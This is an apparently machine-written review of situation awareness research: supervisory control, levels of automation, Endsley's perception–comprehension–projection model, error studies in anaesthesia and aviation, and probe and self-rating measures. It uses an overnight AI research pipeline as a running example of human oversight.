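# Situation awareness over automated systems: perception, comprehension and projection

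## What it means to supervise an automated system

Situation awareness is a person's current knowledge of the relevant facts of a changing situation, what those facts mean, and how the situation is likely to develop. Pilots used the phrase before researchers did, and by some accounts American aircrews back from Korea and Vietnam thought situation awareness decided who won a dogfight. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment fit together, took up the phrase in the 1980s, when computers were taking over more of the work in the cockpit. Pilots had more to keep track of as they did less by hand. Operators of power stations and chemical plants went through much the same change, and so have people who now hand their work to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks.

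### From doing the task to supervising it

Engineers call the new job supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, describe it as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarize what happened. How closely the manager has to be involved depends on how intelligent the staff are. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a book chapter on the same subject, likens the machine to a "talented assistant" and notes that the operator has to estimate the system's state before deciding whether to step in.

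The simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger approaching and presses the button that reopens the doors. For a case closer to present concerns, suppose a researcher supervises an automated research pipeline, a chain of AI agents that proposes experiments, writes the code for them, runs them, analyses the results and reports. At six in the evening she asks it whether removing near-duplicate documents from the training data makes small language models more accurate, and gives it a budget of forty training runs on models of several sizes. She then goes home, and at eight the next morning she finds a report.

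Sheridan and Hennessy break a supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps:

1. planning, which includes setting subgoals;
2. instructing the computer;
3. monitoring what it does and making small adjustments;
4. intervening to override the automatic controller where necessary;
5. learning from the experience so as to plan better.

Feedback is very quick within the monitoring step, slower between intervening and instructing, and slowest between learning and planning. In the overnight pipeline, the quick loop is missing while the researcher is asleep. Sheridan, in *Automation*, a short statement on the field, counts six functions because he lists diagnosing problems as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. His list seems better here, since a supervisor can see that something has gone wrong without knowing what it is.

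Supervisory control has a strict sense and a looser one, and the difference affects how well anyone can foresee what a system will do. In the strict sense, a computer closes a control loop by taking in new information from its surroundings and acting on it, with only blanket authorisation from the supervisor. The looser sense also covers a computer that condenses data into a display, or expands a command into detailed actions, without responding to the results. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that the supervisor may not know which of the two she is dealing with, because she sees and acts only through the computer. Suppose she finds a report on her screen after the pipeline has done forty runs overnight. If it worked through a fixed list, she knew in the evening what it would do all night, but if it used the first ten results to choose the other thirty runs, its course depended on choices that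 nobody watched.

A supervisor cannot be aware of all events in an automated system at once, and might be unable to weigh every relevant factor even with all the information available. Sheridan and Hennessy attribute these limits to the two main features of such systems, their complexity and partial autonomy. Ideally, the system would supply only the information needed for a particular decision, in the most understandable form, along with alerts to conditions that may need attention and some indication of what the alternatives would lead to. Supervision is harder when one controller directs several others, because the activity at each level is only loosely tied to the rest and much of it is hidden from the supervisor. This arrangement is efficient in normal conditions, but in abnormal ones the supervisor may struggle to establish what state the system is in.

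### Stages, levels and degree of automation

A machine can take over part of a task and leave the rest to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Its premise is that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. The model divides a task into four stages, in the order a person would handle them: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The machine can have more or less authority at each stage.

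| Stage | A hospital system | The pipeline with little authority | The pipeline with much authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Draws attention to abnormal symptoms | Gathers every log for the researcher to read | Selects the logs she will see |
| Analysing information | Combines the symptoms into a diagnosis | Plots the results and leaves the reading to her | Writes the finding |
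| Choosing an action | Recommends a treatment | Lists several possible next experiments | Picks the next experiment |
| Carrying out the action | Runs the infusion pump | Starts each run after she approves it | Starts runs without asking |

The best-known scale of authority predates the four stages. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised its ten levels in 1978 for the control of undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At intermediate levels, the computer offers a selection of options or, higher up, chooses one and acts unless the person vetoes it. At the highest level, it decides and acts alone. The level at one stage is largely independent of the level at another. For example, a hospital could automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment to the physician, or let the physician's diagnosis trigger an automatic choice of treatment.

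The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, judged by the stages it covers and its level of authority at each. Other things being equal, a system is more automated if it has a higher level at the same stage or the same level at a later stage, and more automated still if it goes further on both. A later stage counts as more automation partly because a system that automates a late stage usually automates the earlier ones too. Degrees of automation can only be ranked, not measured, and some pairs of systems can't be ranked. For example, one pipeline might analyse results entirely by itself but leave the choice of the next experiment to the researcher, while another gives her only rough plots but starts the next experiment unless she objects. Neither has the higher degree of automation, because there is no common unit for comparing authority over analysis with authority over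 action.

Researchers care about the ranking because it may help predict the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty people have in detecting and diagnosing a failure, and in taking over, when they have only been watching the automation. They disagree about how well it does so outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by David Kaber, agree with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the field should turn from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face. The four stages can still be used to describe what a machine does, but the objection is a reason for caution about inferring what a supervisor will know from the machine's place in the ranking.

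### The three levels of situation awareness

What the supervisor knows is called situation awareness, and the engineer Mica Endsley gave its standard definition in 1988. She defined it as perceiving the elements of the environment within some volume of time and space, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their status into the near future. Perception (Level 1) is noticing the relevant facts, such as a reading, an alarm or a failed run. Comprehension (Level 2) is understanding what those facts together mean for one's goals. Projection (Level 3) is anticipating the future states of the system and its surroundings.

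(The word "level" thus does double duty in this literature. Levels of automation grade the machine's authority, while levels of awareness grade the person's knowledge.)

For the researcher on the morning after, perception would mean noticing that six of the forty runs stopped at their time limit, and that all six were large models training on the data with the duplicates left in. Comprehension would mean realising that the average for the unfiltered data now comes mostly from small models, which are less accurate anyway, so filtering looks more useful than it is. Projection would mean foreseeing that the pipeline, which plans each night's experiments from the previous night's averages, will spend the coming night testing ever stricter filters for a gain that may not exist.

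Every number in the report might be correct, and she might still reach only the first of these levels, or not even that. The example also suggests why projection is the demanding level. To project, she needs to know how the pipeline decides what to do next, and no single night's results contain that information.

Endsley defines situation awareness as a state of knowledge. The activity that produces this knowledge, such as scanning a display, opening a log or asking a colleague, is called situation assessment, and two people can reach the same awareness in different ways. The definition also ties awareness to a region and a period. The near future may be the next minute of flight for a pilot, while for the researcher it is at least the next batch of runs.

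### Mental models, workload and trust

People easily confuse situation awareness with three related concepts. The closest is the mental model, a person's lasting knowledge of how a system works, which she uses to interpret and predict its states. Knowing that the pipeline stops any run after a fixed time and leaves stopped runs out of its averages is part of the researcher's mental model, while knowing that it stopped six runs last night, and which six, is part of her situation awareness. She could have either without the other. With only the mental model, she would know that averages can mislead in this way but not that they just had. She would have no reason to distrust the comparison if she knew only which runs were stopped.

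Sheridan and Hennessy call the ability to predict the consequences of actions fundamental to control, and they expect it to reside partly in a model inside the computer and partly in the operator's mental model. Comprehension and projection draw on both models. The operator's mental model is hard to inspect. Sheridan considers inferring people's mental models "still very primitive", and concedes that some would say it cannot be done. Situation awareness is somewhat easier to assess, because an investigator can ask about the present case, such as how many runs failed last night, and check the answer against the facts.

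Workload is the demand that tasks make on a person's limited mental resources. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* argues that automation changed the workload problem from having too much to do to needing more discipline and thought to oversee the machine. Its central thesis is that a crew achieves awareness through active attention and inference, which use mental resources, so staying aware is itself part of the workload. The researcher's workload on a given morning is therefore weak evidence of how aware she is. If she reads the report in five minutes, she may have understood it at once or looked at nothing else, and three hours in the logs can still leave her confused.

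Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose if it fails. Sheridan lists reliability, robustness, familiarity, understandability and the explanation of intentions among its foundations. Trust and awareness affect each other. Sheridan and Hennessy note that what a supervisor can find out about a system's state, especially when something is abnormal, influences whether she trusts it. The more she trusts it, the less she is likely to check. After a hundred good nights, the researcher may be right to trust the pipeline in general, but she can't tell from that trust whether it worked on the hundred and first.

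Some critics doubt that any of these concepts should count as scientific. They call situation awareness a folk concept and suspect that it is circular, because an investigator concludes from an operator's mistake that the operator lost awareness, then explains the mistake by the loss of awareness. In a later paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reject these criticisms of situation awareness, workload and trust, and argue that all three help us understand and predict how people and complex systems perform together. Their reply is convincing only when researchers measure awareness separately from the performance it is meant to explain. An accident report that concludes "the crew lost situation awareness" with no evidence beyond the accident is circular.

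The separate measurement would have to include the researcher's prediction of what the pipeline will do next, stated before the pipeline does it. Her mistakes may take weeks to surface, and a polished report can look the same whether or not she has understood the night's work. It is an open question whether a supervisor like her can predict what an automated pipeline will do or can only review what it has already produced.

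## How perception, comprehension and projection build on one another

Endsley published the best-known version of her model in 1995, but she had worked out much of the mechanism a year earlier in a conference chapter, *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making*. In it, she describes awareness as something people build up over time from what they sense and already know.

### From a goal to a prediction

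The process usually starts with a goal, because people look for the information they need. The researcher with the overnight pipeline wants to know whether filtering out duplicates improves accuracy, so she looks first at the accuracy figures. If she wanted to cut the computing bill instead, she would start with the running times and notice the six stopped runs at once.

What a person notices can also change her goals. Before she concentrates on anything, her senses pick out simple features such as colour, movement and closeness across the whole scene, and she is likely to attend next to whatever stands out. A red warning beside one run may draw the researcher away from the accuracy figures and give her the new goal of finding a fault. She has to let some warnings interrupt her goals to catch emergencies, but if she followed every one, she would never finish reading the display.

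The cues she notices then bring a mental model to mind, which she uses to interpret them. In Endsley's military example, a pilot sees three enemy aircraft close together in a particular area and infers from the pattern what they are trying to do. A novice might see the aircraft just as clearly but be unable to infer anything from them.

People project by running a mental model forward from the present state. A pilot who knows where an enemy aircraft is, and that it is on the offensive, can work out how it is likely to attack. An air traffic controller combines traffic patterns to predict which runways will be free and where aircraft might collide. Both need to know how the situation has been changing as well as its current state, so a single look at a display is a poor basis for a prediction. Their expectations then influence where they look next.

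Endsley separates awareness from the decision that follows it. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. Drawing on work by the psychologist Gary Klein, Endsley attributes the error to the crew's belief that the aircraft was hostile, rather than to the decision to warn off a hostile aircraft and fire if it ignored the warning. The crew had confusing identification signals and no direct information on changes in the aircraft's altitude. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, also stresses the distinction between awareness and choice, but the two can be hard to separate in practice. Klein found that experienced fire commanders seldom compared options, because once they had recognised the kind of fire, they usually knew what to do.

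### Limits of attention and memory

A person can't attend to everything that matters. Endsley cites a study in which pilots divided their limited attention among items according to how much each could contribute to the task. Once that attention is used up, a pilot who watches one aircraft more closely will know less about the others. This trade-off may arise quickly in a complex setting.

Working memory, the small store in which people briefly hold and manipulate information, is the other bottleneck. A beginner has to use it to combine the readings, compare the result with her goals and work out what will happen next. Projection suffers most because she has to fit both the present situation and its possible futures into the same limited space. Wickens singles out this third level for its importance and its challenges.

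Experts use long-term memory to get around much of the problem. They match a whole pattern of cues to a familiar type of situation, sometimes almost immediately, and recall what they know about that type. They also need to search less, because people perceive information more easily when they know in advance where it will appear or what form it will take.

With a good mental model, a person can even infer facts that nobody perceived. Suppose the morning report lists thirty-four results where the researcher expected forty. If she knows that the pipeline drops any run that exceeds its time limit, she can infer without opening a log that six runs were too slow. She would usually be right, and would understand the night better than a colleague who had read every log without knowing why runs stop. But if the six runs had crashed because a disk was full, she would draw the same conclusion from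 her model and have no reason to doubt it.

### Errors at each level

Endsley sorted errors of awareness by the level at which they occur. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) applied her taxonomy to incidents that hospital staff in Germany had reported anonymously, and its cases illustrate every category.

| Level | What went wrong | Example from the hospital reports |
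|---|---|---|
| Perception | The information was not available | A handover may have left out the concentrated adrenaline still in a patient's infusion lines |
| Perception | The information was hard to detect | An emergency physician did not hear the pager over the noise of intensive care |
| Perception | The person did not monitor it | Staff moved a patient without a monitor and found a systolic blood pressure of 60 on arrival |
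| Perception | The person misperceived it | Someone used a starch solution that looked like saline |
| Perception | The person forgot it | The physician in the adrenaline case may have heard about the drug and forgotten |
| Comprehension | The mental model was missing or incomplete | An anaesthetist left a suction catheter where the surgeon's stapler pinned it |
| Comprehension | The person used the wrong mental model | Staff unfamiliar with a type of syringe pump gave a large dose by accident |
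| Comprehension | The person relied too much on default values | A nurse prepared a drug at the usual strength, fifty times what this patient needed |
| Projection | The mental model was missing or incomplete | An anaesthetist saw an old tracheostomy scar but did not prepare for a difficult intubation |
| Projection | The person extended a current trend too far | A hip operation went well until the surgeon inserted bone cement and the patient's heart rate collapsed |

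The best-known count of situation awareness errors by level comes from aviation. In 1996 Jones and Endsley analysed 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from people in American aviation. They attributed 76.3% of the errors to perception, 20.3% to comprehension and 3.4% to projection.

In the German study, two experts independently reviewed 200 reports. They identified the critical action in each case, such as giving the wrong drug, and then asked whether inadequate awareness lay behind it. They found an awareness error in 163 cases, or 81.5%. Perception errors accounted for 38.0% of all cases, comprehension errors for 31.5% and projection errors for 12.0%. If we exclude the cases without an awareness error, to make the figures comparable with the aviation ones, the shares are about 47%, 39% and 15%. The share of projection errors was therefore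 more than four times as large as in aviation.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that the nature of the work explains part of the difference. A pilot always has an altimeter, but an anaesthetist has to decide which information to seek and whether it justifies an invasive measure, such as a line into an artery. They also suggest that hospital staff may lack training and experience. Their data give little support to the point about experience, because the level at which errors occurred did not vary with the reporter's years of work.

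These counts probably understate errors of projection, because when several linked errors occurred in one case, the experts recorded only the most basic. If staff did not use a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and so did not realise that the patient was short of oxygen, the experts would count the case once, under perception. The 12% is therefore the share of cases in which awareness first failed at projection. The share in which people failed to foresee what was coming is almost certainly larger. In the case of the stapled catheter, for example, the experts also noted a problem of projection but coded the error as one of comprehension.

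The definition of a projection error also lowers the count of such errors, because it covers only cases in which the person understood the present situation well but misjudged the future. A missing mental model has one category under comprehension and another under projection, and the two are hard to tell apart in a short narrative. The experts initially agreed on the level of the error in only 66.9% of cases. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.48 for the level and 0.69 for whether there was an awareness error at all.

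Incident reports are also a poor source of evidence on missing predictions. A nurse can write down which alarm she missed, but she is less likely to recall that she had no expectation about the next ten minutes. If she predicted wrongly and nothing bad happened, she probably won't file a report. But hindsight can inflate the count of projection failures. The experts coded the bone cement case as an over-projection of current trends, though nothing in the published narrative suggests that the patient had shown any warning signs. Nobody knows how far these biases offset one another, but the coding rule alone makes 12% a poor estimate of how often people fail to foresee trouble.

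### Objections to the model

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argues that the three levels rank how good a person's awareness is, and that a person need not pass through them in order. She is replying to critics who read the model as a sequence in which a person gathers all the data, then understands it, then predicts, which is plainly not how people work. She says that this and other criticisms misunderstand her model. *Situation awareness*, a practitioners' guide from Human Factors 101, likewise says that someone who understands the situation has better awareness than someone who has only read the data on a screen.

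One of the hospital cases supports the reply. A team inserted a breathing tube, apparently correctly, but measured no carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. They assumed a blocked airway and tried to force air in. They learned that the tube was in the oesophagus only when a senior colleague looked through a bronchoscope. A failure to understand prompted the search for new information, so comprehension guided perception.

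However, this reply creates a problem for counting errors. Schulz and colleagues justify recording only the most basic error on the grounds that errors at lower levels necessarily cause errors at higher ones. But if a good mental model can fill in a fact that nobody perceived, a gap in perception need not cause an error in comprehension. Researchers can't consistently treat the levels as a ranking when they defend the three-level model and as a causal chain when they count errors.

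Kip Smith and Peter Hancock made a related objection in 1995, building on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's account of perception as a continuing cycle. In this cycle, a person's knowledge directs her exploration of the world, and what she finds changes that knowledge. Smith and Hancock held that awareness belongs to this exchange with the surroundings, and that a description of someone's knowledge at one moment leaves out the most important part. Endsley answers that her model has a feedback loop, since people act on the environment and then perceive the results. Her critics find the loop too simple because it reduces the environment to a single arrow into a box marked "awareness".

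This dispute seems to be more about emphasis than mechanism, because both sides accept that expectations guide perception and perception corrects expectations. But it affects how researchers measure awareness. A researcher who thinks of awareness as a state of knowledge can stop a task and ask questions, while one who thinks of it as a cycle will worry that stopping the task interrupts what she wants to study.

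Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues disagree with Endsley. They hold that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and tools, and emerges from the interactions between them. One of the German cases shows the appeal of this view. A nurse had programmed a syringe pump for propofol, an anaesthetic, but the syringe in it held the painkiller remifentanil. The syringe label named remifentanil, while the pump's display named propofol in small print. Nobody compared the two for hours. An account of what one physician knew would leave out how the information was divided between the label, the display and the nurse.

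Endsley objects that displays hold data but are not aware of anything. She also argues that if a system can have awareness, it would seem to be enough for the necessary knowledge to exist somewhere in it. She had already taken the opposite position on teams in her 1994 chapter, where she argued that if two members both need a fact, it does not help that one knows it perfectly if the other does not know it at all.

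A case from the emergency department illustrates her point. A patient with dementia had fallen out of bed, and a medical student noticed that he had neck pain and that nobody had fitted a collar. The student said nothing, so the people treating the patient didn't know what the student had noticed. A scan later showed fractures of the top two vertebrae. Advocates of the distributed view reply that Endsley misreads them, since they study how knowledge reaches the people who need it and do not claim that it is enough for someone present to have it. Their approach is better suited to explaining why the student's observation went no further. Endsley's is still needed to establish what each person knew, which is what matters when one supervisor has to decide whether to intervene.

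The charge of circularity is more serious. John Flach accepted situation awareness as a label for a phenomenon worth studying, but warned in 1995 against treating its loss as a cause. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that the concept replaces one broad label with another and is hard to prove wrong. The objection also matters in practice because investigators and courts use the term. Critics cite the case of Karl-Heinz Lilgert, a Canadian ferry officer convicted in 2013, as an example of prosecutors turning a research concept into a duty always to be aware.

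In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concept of situation awareness by arguing that investigators can check a person's beliefs and predictions against a "ground truth", the actual course of events. That defence holds for experiments but not for the incident counts, because the experts in the hospital study started from the critical action and inferred what the person must have missed. Their figure of 81.5% shows that the vocabulary fits most incidents, but it is not evidence that better awareness would have prevented them.

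### Does better awareness go with better performance?

Researchers can test whether awareness and performance are related if they measure the two separately. In *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, Bakdash and colleagues (2021) combined 678 correlations from 77 papers that used ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Differences in measured awareness would account for about 7% of the differences in performance. The plausible range for individual results was wide, from −0.15 to 0.60. Bakdash and colleagues call this validity weak on average and conclude that interventions which improve awareness may not improve performance much, and that the major theories may need revision.

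A newer meta-analysis is more favourable. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covered 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, with 265 effect sizes, and found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. The two conclusions may be closer than they sound. A correlation of about 0.3 is commonly called medium, so what one author calls "moderate" can be close to what another calls "weak". Both papers also report associations, and people who are good at a task may be more aware because they are good at it.

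Endsley separates awareness from decision, so a modest correlation between awareness and performance is roughly what we would expect. A person who understands a situation perfectly may still choose badly or have no time to act, and one who understands little may follow a procedure that happens to work. Poor measures could also hide a stronger relationship. But if defenders of the model explained away every weak result like this, they would confirm Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint that nothing could count against the concept. The evidence so far supports awareness as one contributor to performance, but not the stronger claim that awareness largely determines it.

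Yuan and colleagues also examined seven factors that might influence awareness and found that the type of task was most strongly associated with it. This gives some support to the critics who want more attention paid to the situation and less to the operator's mind. It is also a reason to be cautious about applying results from a cockpit or an operating theatre to a supervisor doing quite different work.

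## Measuring awareness by asking questions during the task

The most direct way to find out what a person knows about a situation is to ask her and check the answer. A probe is a question about the current situation that the person answers during the task. It can reveal that an air traffic controller has misread the traffic even when nothing goes wrong, so it measures awareness separately from performance. But a controller with a dozen aircraft could answer hundreds of questions about them, and most of the answers would have no bearing on her job, so researchers first have to establish what she needs to know.

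### From goals to questions

The usual method for choosing the questions is goal-directed task analysis. An analyst interviews experienced people about the goals of a job, the decisions each goal involves and the knowledge each decision requires, then sorts that knowledge into the three levels. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) recommends the method to military testers, who often have to judge whether new equipment improves its users' awareness.

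In *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, Endsley and Rodgers (1994) analysed the work of controllers who handle aircraft between airports. They questioned eight experienced specialists and drew on existing task analyses and videotapes of simulated traffic.

One of an air traffic controller's goals is to keep aircraft apart, usually by at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. For example, she has to decide whether two aircraft on crossing paths need new instructions. To do this, she must perceive each aircraft's position, altitude, speed and heading, comprehend whether each is following its clearance (permission to fly a certain route and altitude), and project whether and when the two will come too close. An analyst can turn any of these items into a probe.

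The analysis determines what counts as awareness for the rest of the study. If the experts forget to mention something important, no probe will cover it, and a controller who is ignorant of it can still get full marks. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier reviews, points out that the published guidance explains the sequence of steps but gives little practical help with them. Scoring the answers is objective, but choosing the probes takes expert judgement. The analysis is also slow, and researchers who move from studying controllers to studying anaesthetists have to begin again.

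### A trial with SAGAT

Endsley's *Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)* (1988) introduced the best-known way of measuring awareness by asking questions during the task. The experimenter freezes a simulation, hides the displays and asks the questions.

A controller first does three to five practice trials to get used to the simulation freezing. In the real trial, she directs simulated traffic for at least three minutes. Then, at a moment she can't predict, the traffic stops and her screens go blank. She has at most two minutes to answer ten to fifteen questions covering all three levels of awareness. The screens then come back and the traffic resumes where it stopped. The next freeze comes three to six minutes later, and each scenario has at least two or three freezes. These numbers come from the protocol Moens and colleagues recommend.

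The freezes come at irregular intervals so that the controller can't memorise the screen just before each one, and the screens go off so that she can't look up the answers. The questions cover a wide range because a controller who had learned to expect only questions about altitude would start watching altitudes more closely than she normally does.

Suppose the experimenter freezes the simulation at seventeen minutes. Aircraft A is flying east at 33,000 feet. Aircraft B is flying north with clearance to climb to 31,000 feet, but it has reached 31,600 and is still climbing at 500 feet a minute. Each is 24 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross and covers 8 nautical miles a minute. Three controllers, Ana, Ben and Carla, have reached this situation in separate trials. The table gives one probe for each level, with invented answers.

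| Level | Probe | Simulator's record | Accepted answers | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is B's altitude? | 31,600 feet | Within 300 feet | 31,500 feet (right) | 31,000 feet (wrong) | 31,800 feet (right) |
| Comprehension | Which aircraft, if any, is not following its clearance? | B | B only | B (right) | None (wrong) | None (wrong) |
| Projection | If every aircraft carries on as it is, which two will first come too close, and when? | A and B, in 2.6 minutes | A and B, within 1 minute of the true time | A and B, in 3 minutes (right) | None (wrong) | A and B, in 5 minutes (wrong) |

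The experimenter can read the answer to the perception probe from the simulator's log, and can answer the comprehension probe by comparing the log with the list of clearances. For the projection probe, the experimenter can run a copy of the simulation forward from the freeze with no new instructions. What happened after the freeze in the real session is a poor guide, because a good controller would turn one of the aircraft as soon as the traffic resumed. In the copy, the horizontal distance between A and B after *t* minutes is √2 × (24 − 8*t*) nautical miles. It falls below five at about 2.6 minutes, when B is only about 120 feet below A.

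The three controllers together score two out of three for perception and one out of three each for comprehension and projection. A real study would collect answers over many freezes and report a percentage for each level or each probe. Moens and colleagues advise against adding the levels together, since a single total would not show which levels had the problem.

Ben's answers probably all came from expecting B to be at 31,000 feet, where it should have been. With B at that height, he had no reason to think anyone was breaking a clearance or that the two aircraft would meet.

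Carla foresaw the conflict but thought it was five minutes away. Her answer is wrong under a tolerance of one minute. Widening the tolerance to three minutes would make it correct and double the group's projection score, without any change in what the group knew. Researchers should base the tolerance on the decision the controller has to make. A controller who believes she has five minutes might wait until it is too late to act, so the one-minute tolerance seems fair here.

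Freezing the task is the most disputed part of the method. Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in 1995 that stopping a simulation may disturb the awareness that researchers want to measure. They also thought that the questions might remind people of knowledge they were not using. In two studies Endsley reported the same year, freezes did not change how people behaved in the rest of the trial, and memory limits did not distort their answers. These studies are better evidence about behaviour than about awareness, since people can act the same way even if their understanding of the situation has changed slightly. Moens and colleagues still list the effect of freezing on awareness as an open question.

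### Probes while the task continues

The psychologist Francis Durso and his colleagues developed the main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in the 1990s. The traffic keeps moving and the displays stay visible. The controller gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when she has a moment to spare. Most people can find the right answer if they look for it, so the researcher mainly scores how long a correct answer takes. The delay before she accepts the question separately indicates her workload.

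Suppose the signal comes at seventeen minutes and Ana accepts the question twelve seconds later. B has climbed another 100 feet by then, so the experimenter has to check her answer against the record for the moment she gives it. When asked which aircraft is not following its clearance, Ana names B in two seconds. Ben looks through the clearances and names B after nine seconds. SPAM would score both answers as correct and rate Ana as more aware.

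Other real-time probes leave out the signal. An experimenter might pose as a controller in the neighbouring sector, call Ana and ask for B's altitude. The call would seem ordinary to her, and the experimenter would record how accurate her reply was and how long it took.

Defenders of SPAM hold that knowing where to find information also counts as awareness. Ana may not remember B's clearance because she knows where her screen shows it. Her SAGAT score would count this as a lack of awareness, even though she could find the clearance in a second while working. Controllers normally have their displays in front of them, so a test that removes them may reward memorising facts that a sensible person would leave on the screen. SPAM is also easier to use where nobody can stop the task.

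The argument is convincing when a person knows that she needs the information. It is weaker in Ben's case. He believed that B had levelled off, so he had no reason to check. In real work, with no probe to make him look, he might not have checked until an alarm sounded. His nine-second answer is a useful measure of how quickly he could correct his mistake once prompted, but it doesn't reveal that he was making one. The probe may also have improved the outcome of the trial, since he could then tell B to stop climbing. SAGAT probes can give hints too, but the controller has to answer with the screens blank, and any one hint is mixed in with a dozen other questions.

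If controllers always postpone questions until quiet moments, SPAM will collect little evidence about the busiest moments, when controllers may be most likely to miss something.

### How the methods compare

Endsley compared the methods in a meta-analysis of 243 studies, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021). She counted a measure as sensitive in a study if it detected a difference that theory predicted, such as between two displays or between novices and experts. SAGAT was sensitive in 94% of studies, real-time probes in 73% and SPAM in 64%. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance about equally well.

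The 94% comes from 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley intended, with freezes during the task, a large enough sample and separate analysis of the levels or probes. Across all 152 studies she assessed for SAGAT's sensitivity, the figure was 85.5%. Part of SAGAT's lead over SPAM therefore comes from excluding studies that used SAGAT badly, though it would still be well ahead if they were included.

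Endsley also looked for evidence that the probes interfered with the task. Six of fifteen SPAM studies (40%) found that the probes harmed performance or affected workload, while none of eleven SAGAT studies did. The SAGAT result is encouraging, but with only eleven studies, the true rate of such findings could still be nearly one in four.

One reason for caution about Endsley's analysis of whether awareness predicted performance is that she invented SAGAT. Another is how she counted results, which Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) examined in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. She gave a paper full marks if it contained at least one statistically significant positive correlation, however many others it reported. When she averaged the correlations, she left out those that were not at least marginally significant.

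The typical paper in their dataset had 24 participants and three correlations. If the true correlation were 0.29, a single test in a study of that size would reach significance 41% of the time. At least one of three independent tests would reach it about 79% of the time (1 − (1 − 0.41)³), and at least one of five about 93% of the time. A high score therefore reflects the number of tests in a paper more than the strength of the relationship between awareness and performance.

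Bakdash and colleagues then analysed all 241 correlations reported in 38 of her 46 papers. The average was 0.29, compared with 0.46 under her method, and 92% of the individual correlations were below her average. Even 0.29 may be too high, because fourteen of the papers mentioned another 139 results in too little detail to include.

They did not reanalyse the sensitivity figures in the same way, but they note that these also relied on the rule of at least one significant result. That rule could favour SAGAT, because a researcher who scores a dozen SAGAT probes separately has a dozen chances to find a difference, compared with one chance for a researcher who reports a single average response time from SPAM. The measure of sensitivity also assumes that the predicted difference existed. If a new display did nothing for awareness, an accurate measure would show no difference, and Endsley's method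 would count that as a failure. The 94% and 64% may still reflect a real advantage for SAGAT, but they are not the probability that each method will detect a change in awareness.

The finding that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance about equally well is better supported. Green and colleagues note that the later meta-analysis by Bakdash and others, which found a weak average link between awareness and performance, came to a similar conclusion about the two methods. *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, by Salmon and colleagues, gives some independent support for freezing the task. It compared freeze probes with ratings and interviews after a planning task, and only the freeze probes had a statistically significant correlation with performance. The three methods didn't correlate with each other, so they were probably measuring different things.

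Moens and colleagues combined fourteen systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies. They identified 38 tools for measuring situation awareness and sorted them into probes, self-ratings, observer ratings and physiological measures such as eye tracking. They call SAGAT the current gold standard, provided that researchers follow the protocol and can safely stop the task, and they recommend other tools for other purposes. They found little evidence of validity or reliability for most of the 38 tools.

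Their verdict is less independent of Endsley's than the number of studies suggests. All the evidence they present for SAGAT's validity comes from her 2020 and 2021 reviews. They acknowledge this, but reply that her reviews drew on more than 200 studies by many authors. This reduces the worry about who ran the experiments, but not about how she counted the results. They also observe that researchers often validate other tools against SAGAT, or against the three-level model it is based on, so a tool that measures something else of value will tend to look bad.

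SAGAT still seems the better choice for a simulated task that an experimenter can pause, mainly because it can detect when a person is confident but wrong. This advantage does not depend on the disputed percentages.

### Why self-ratings give different answers

Asking people how aware they were would take much less effort. The most popular questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which people complete after the task. In its short form, they rate their understanding of the situation, the demand on their attention and their supply of attention. The score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply.

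Suppose Ben rates his understanding 6 out of 7, the demand 5 and his supply of attention 4. His score is 6 − (5 − 4), or 5. On a quieter day with a demand of 2, he would score 8 with the same understanding and supply. In both cases the 6 is his own opinion, and it doesn't reflect his mistake about B's altitude, because people can't report gaps in their knowledge that they haven't noticed.

Endsley's 2020 review, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*, found moderate correlations between SART self-ratings and probe scores in a few studies, but no significant correlation in most. She concluded that self-ratings reflect people's confidence and workload more than their awareness. One study supports the point about confidence particularly well. It asked people both for answers and for how sure they were of them, and found that SART scores rose with confidence and fell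 with accuracy.

Moens and colleagues report a positive correlation between SART scores and ratings of task load, although by the formula alone, heavier demand should lower the score. Perhaps busy people feel they are concentrating harder and so rate their supply of attention higher. Whatever the explanation, a tester can't tell from a change in the score whether understanding has changed or only effort.

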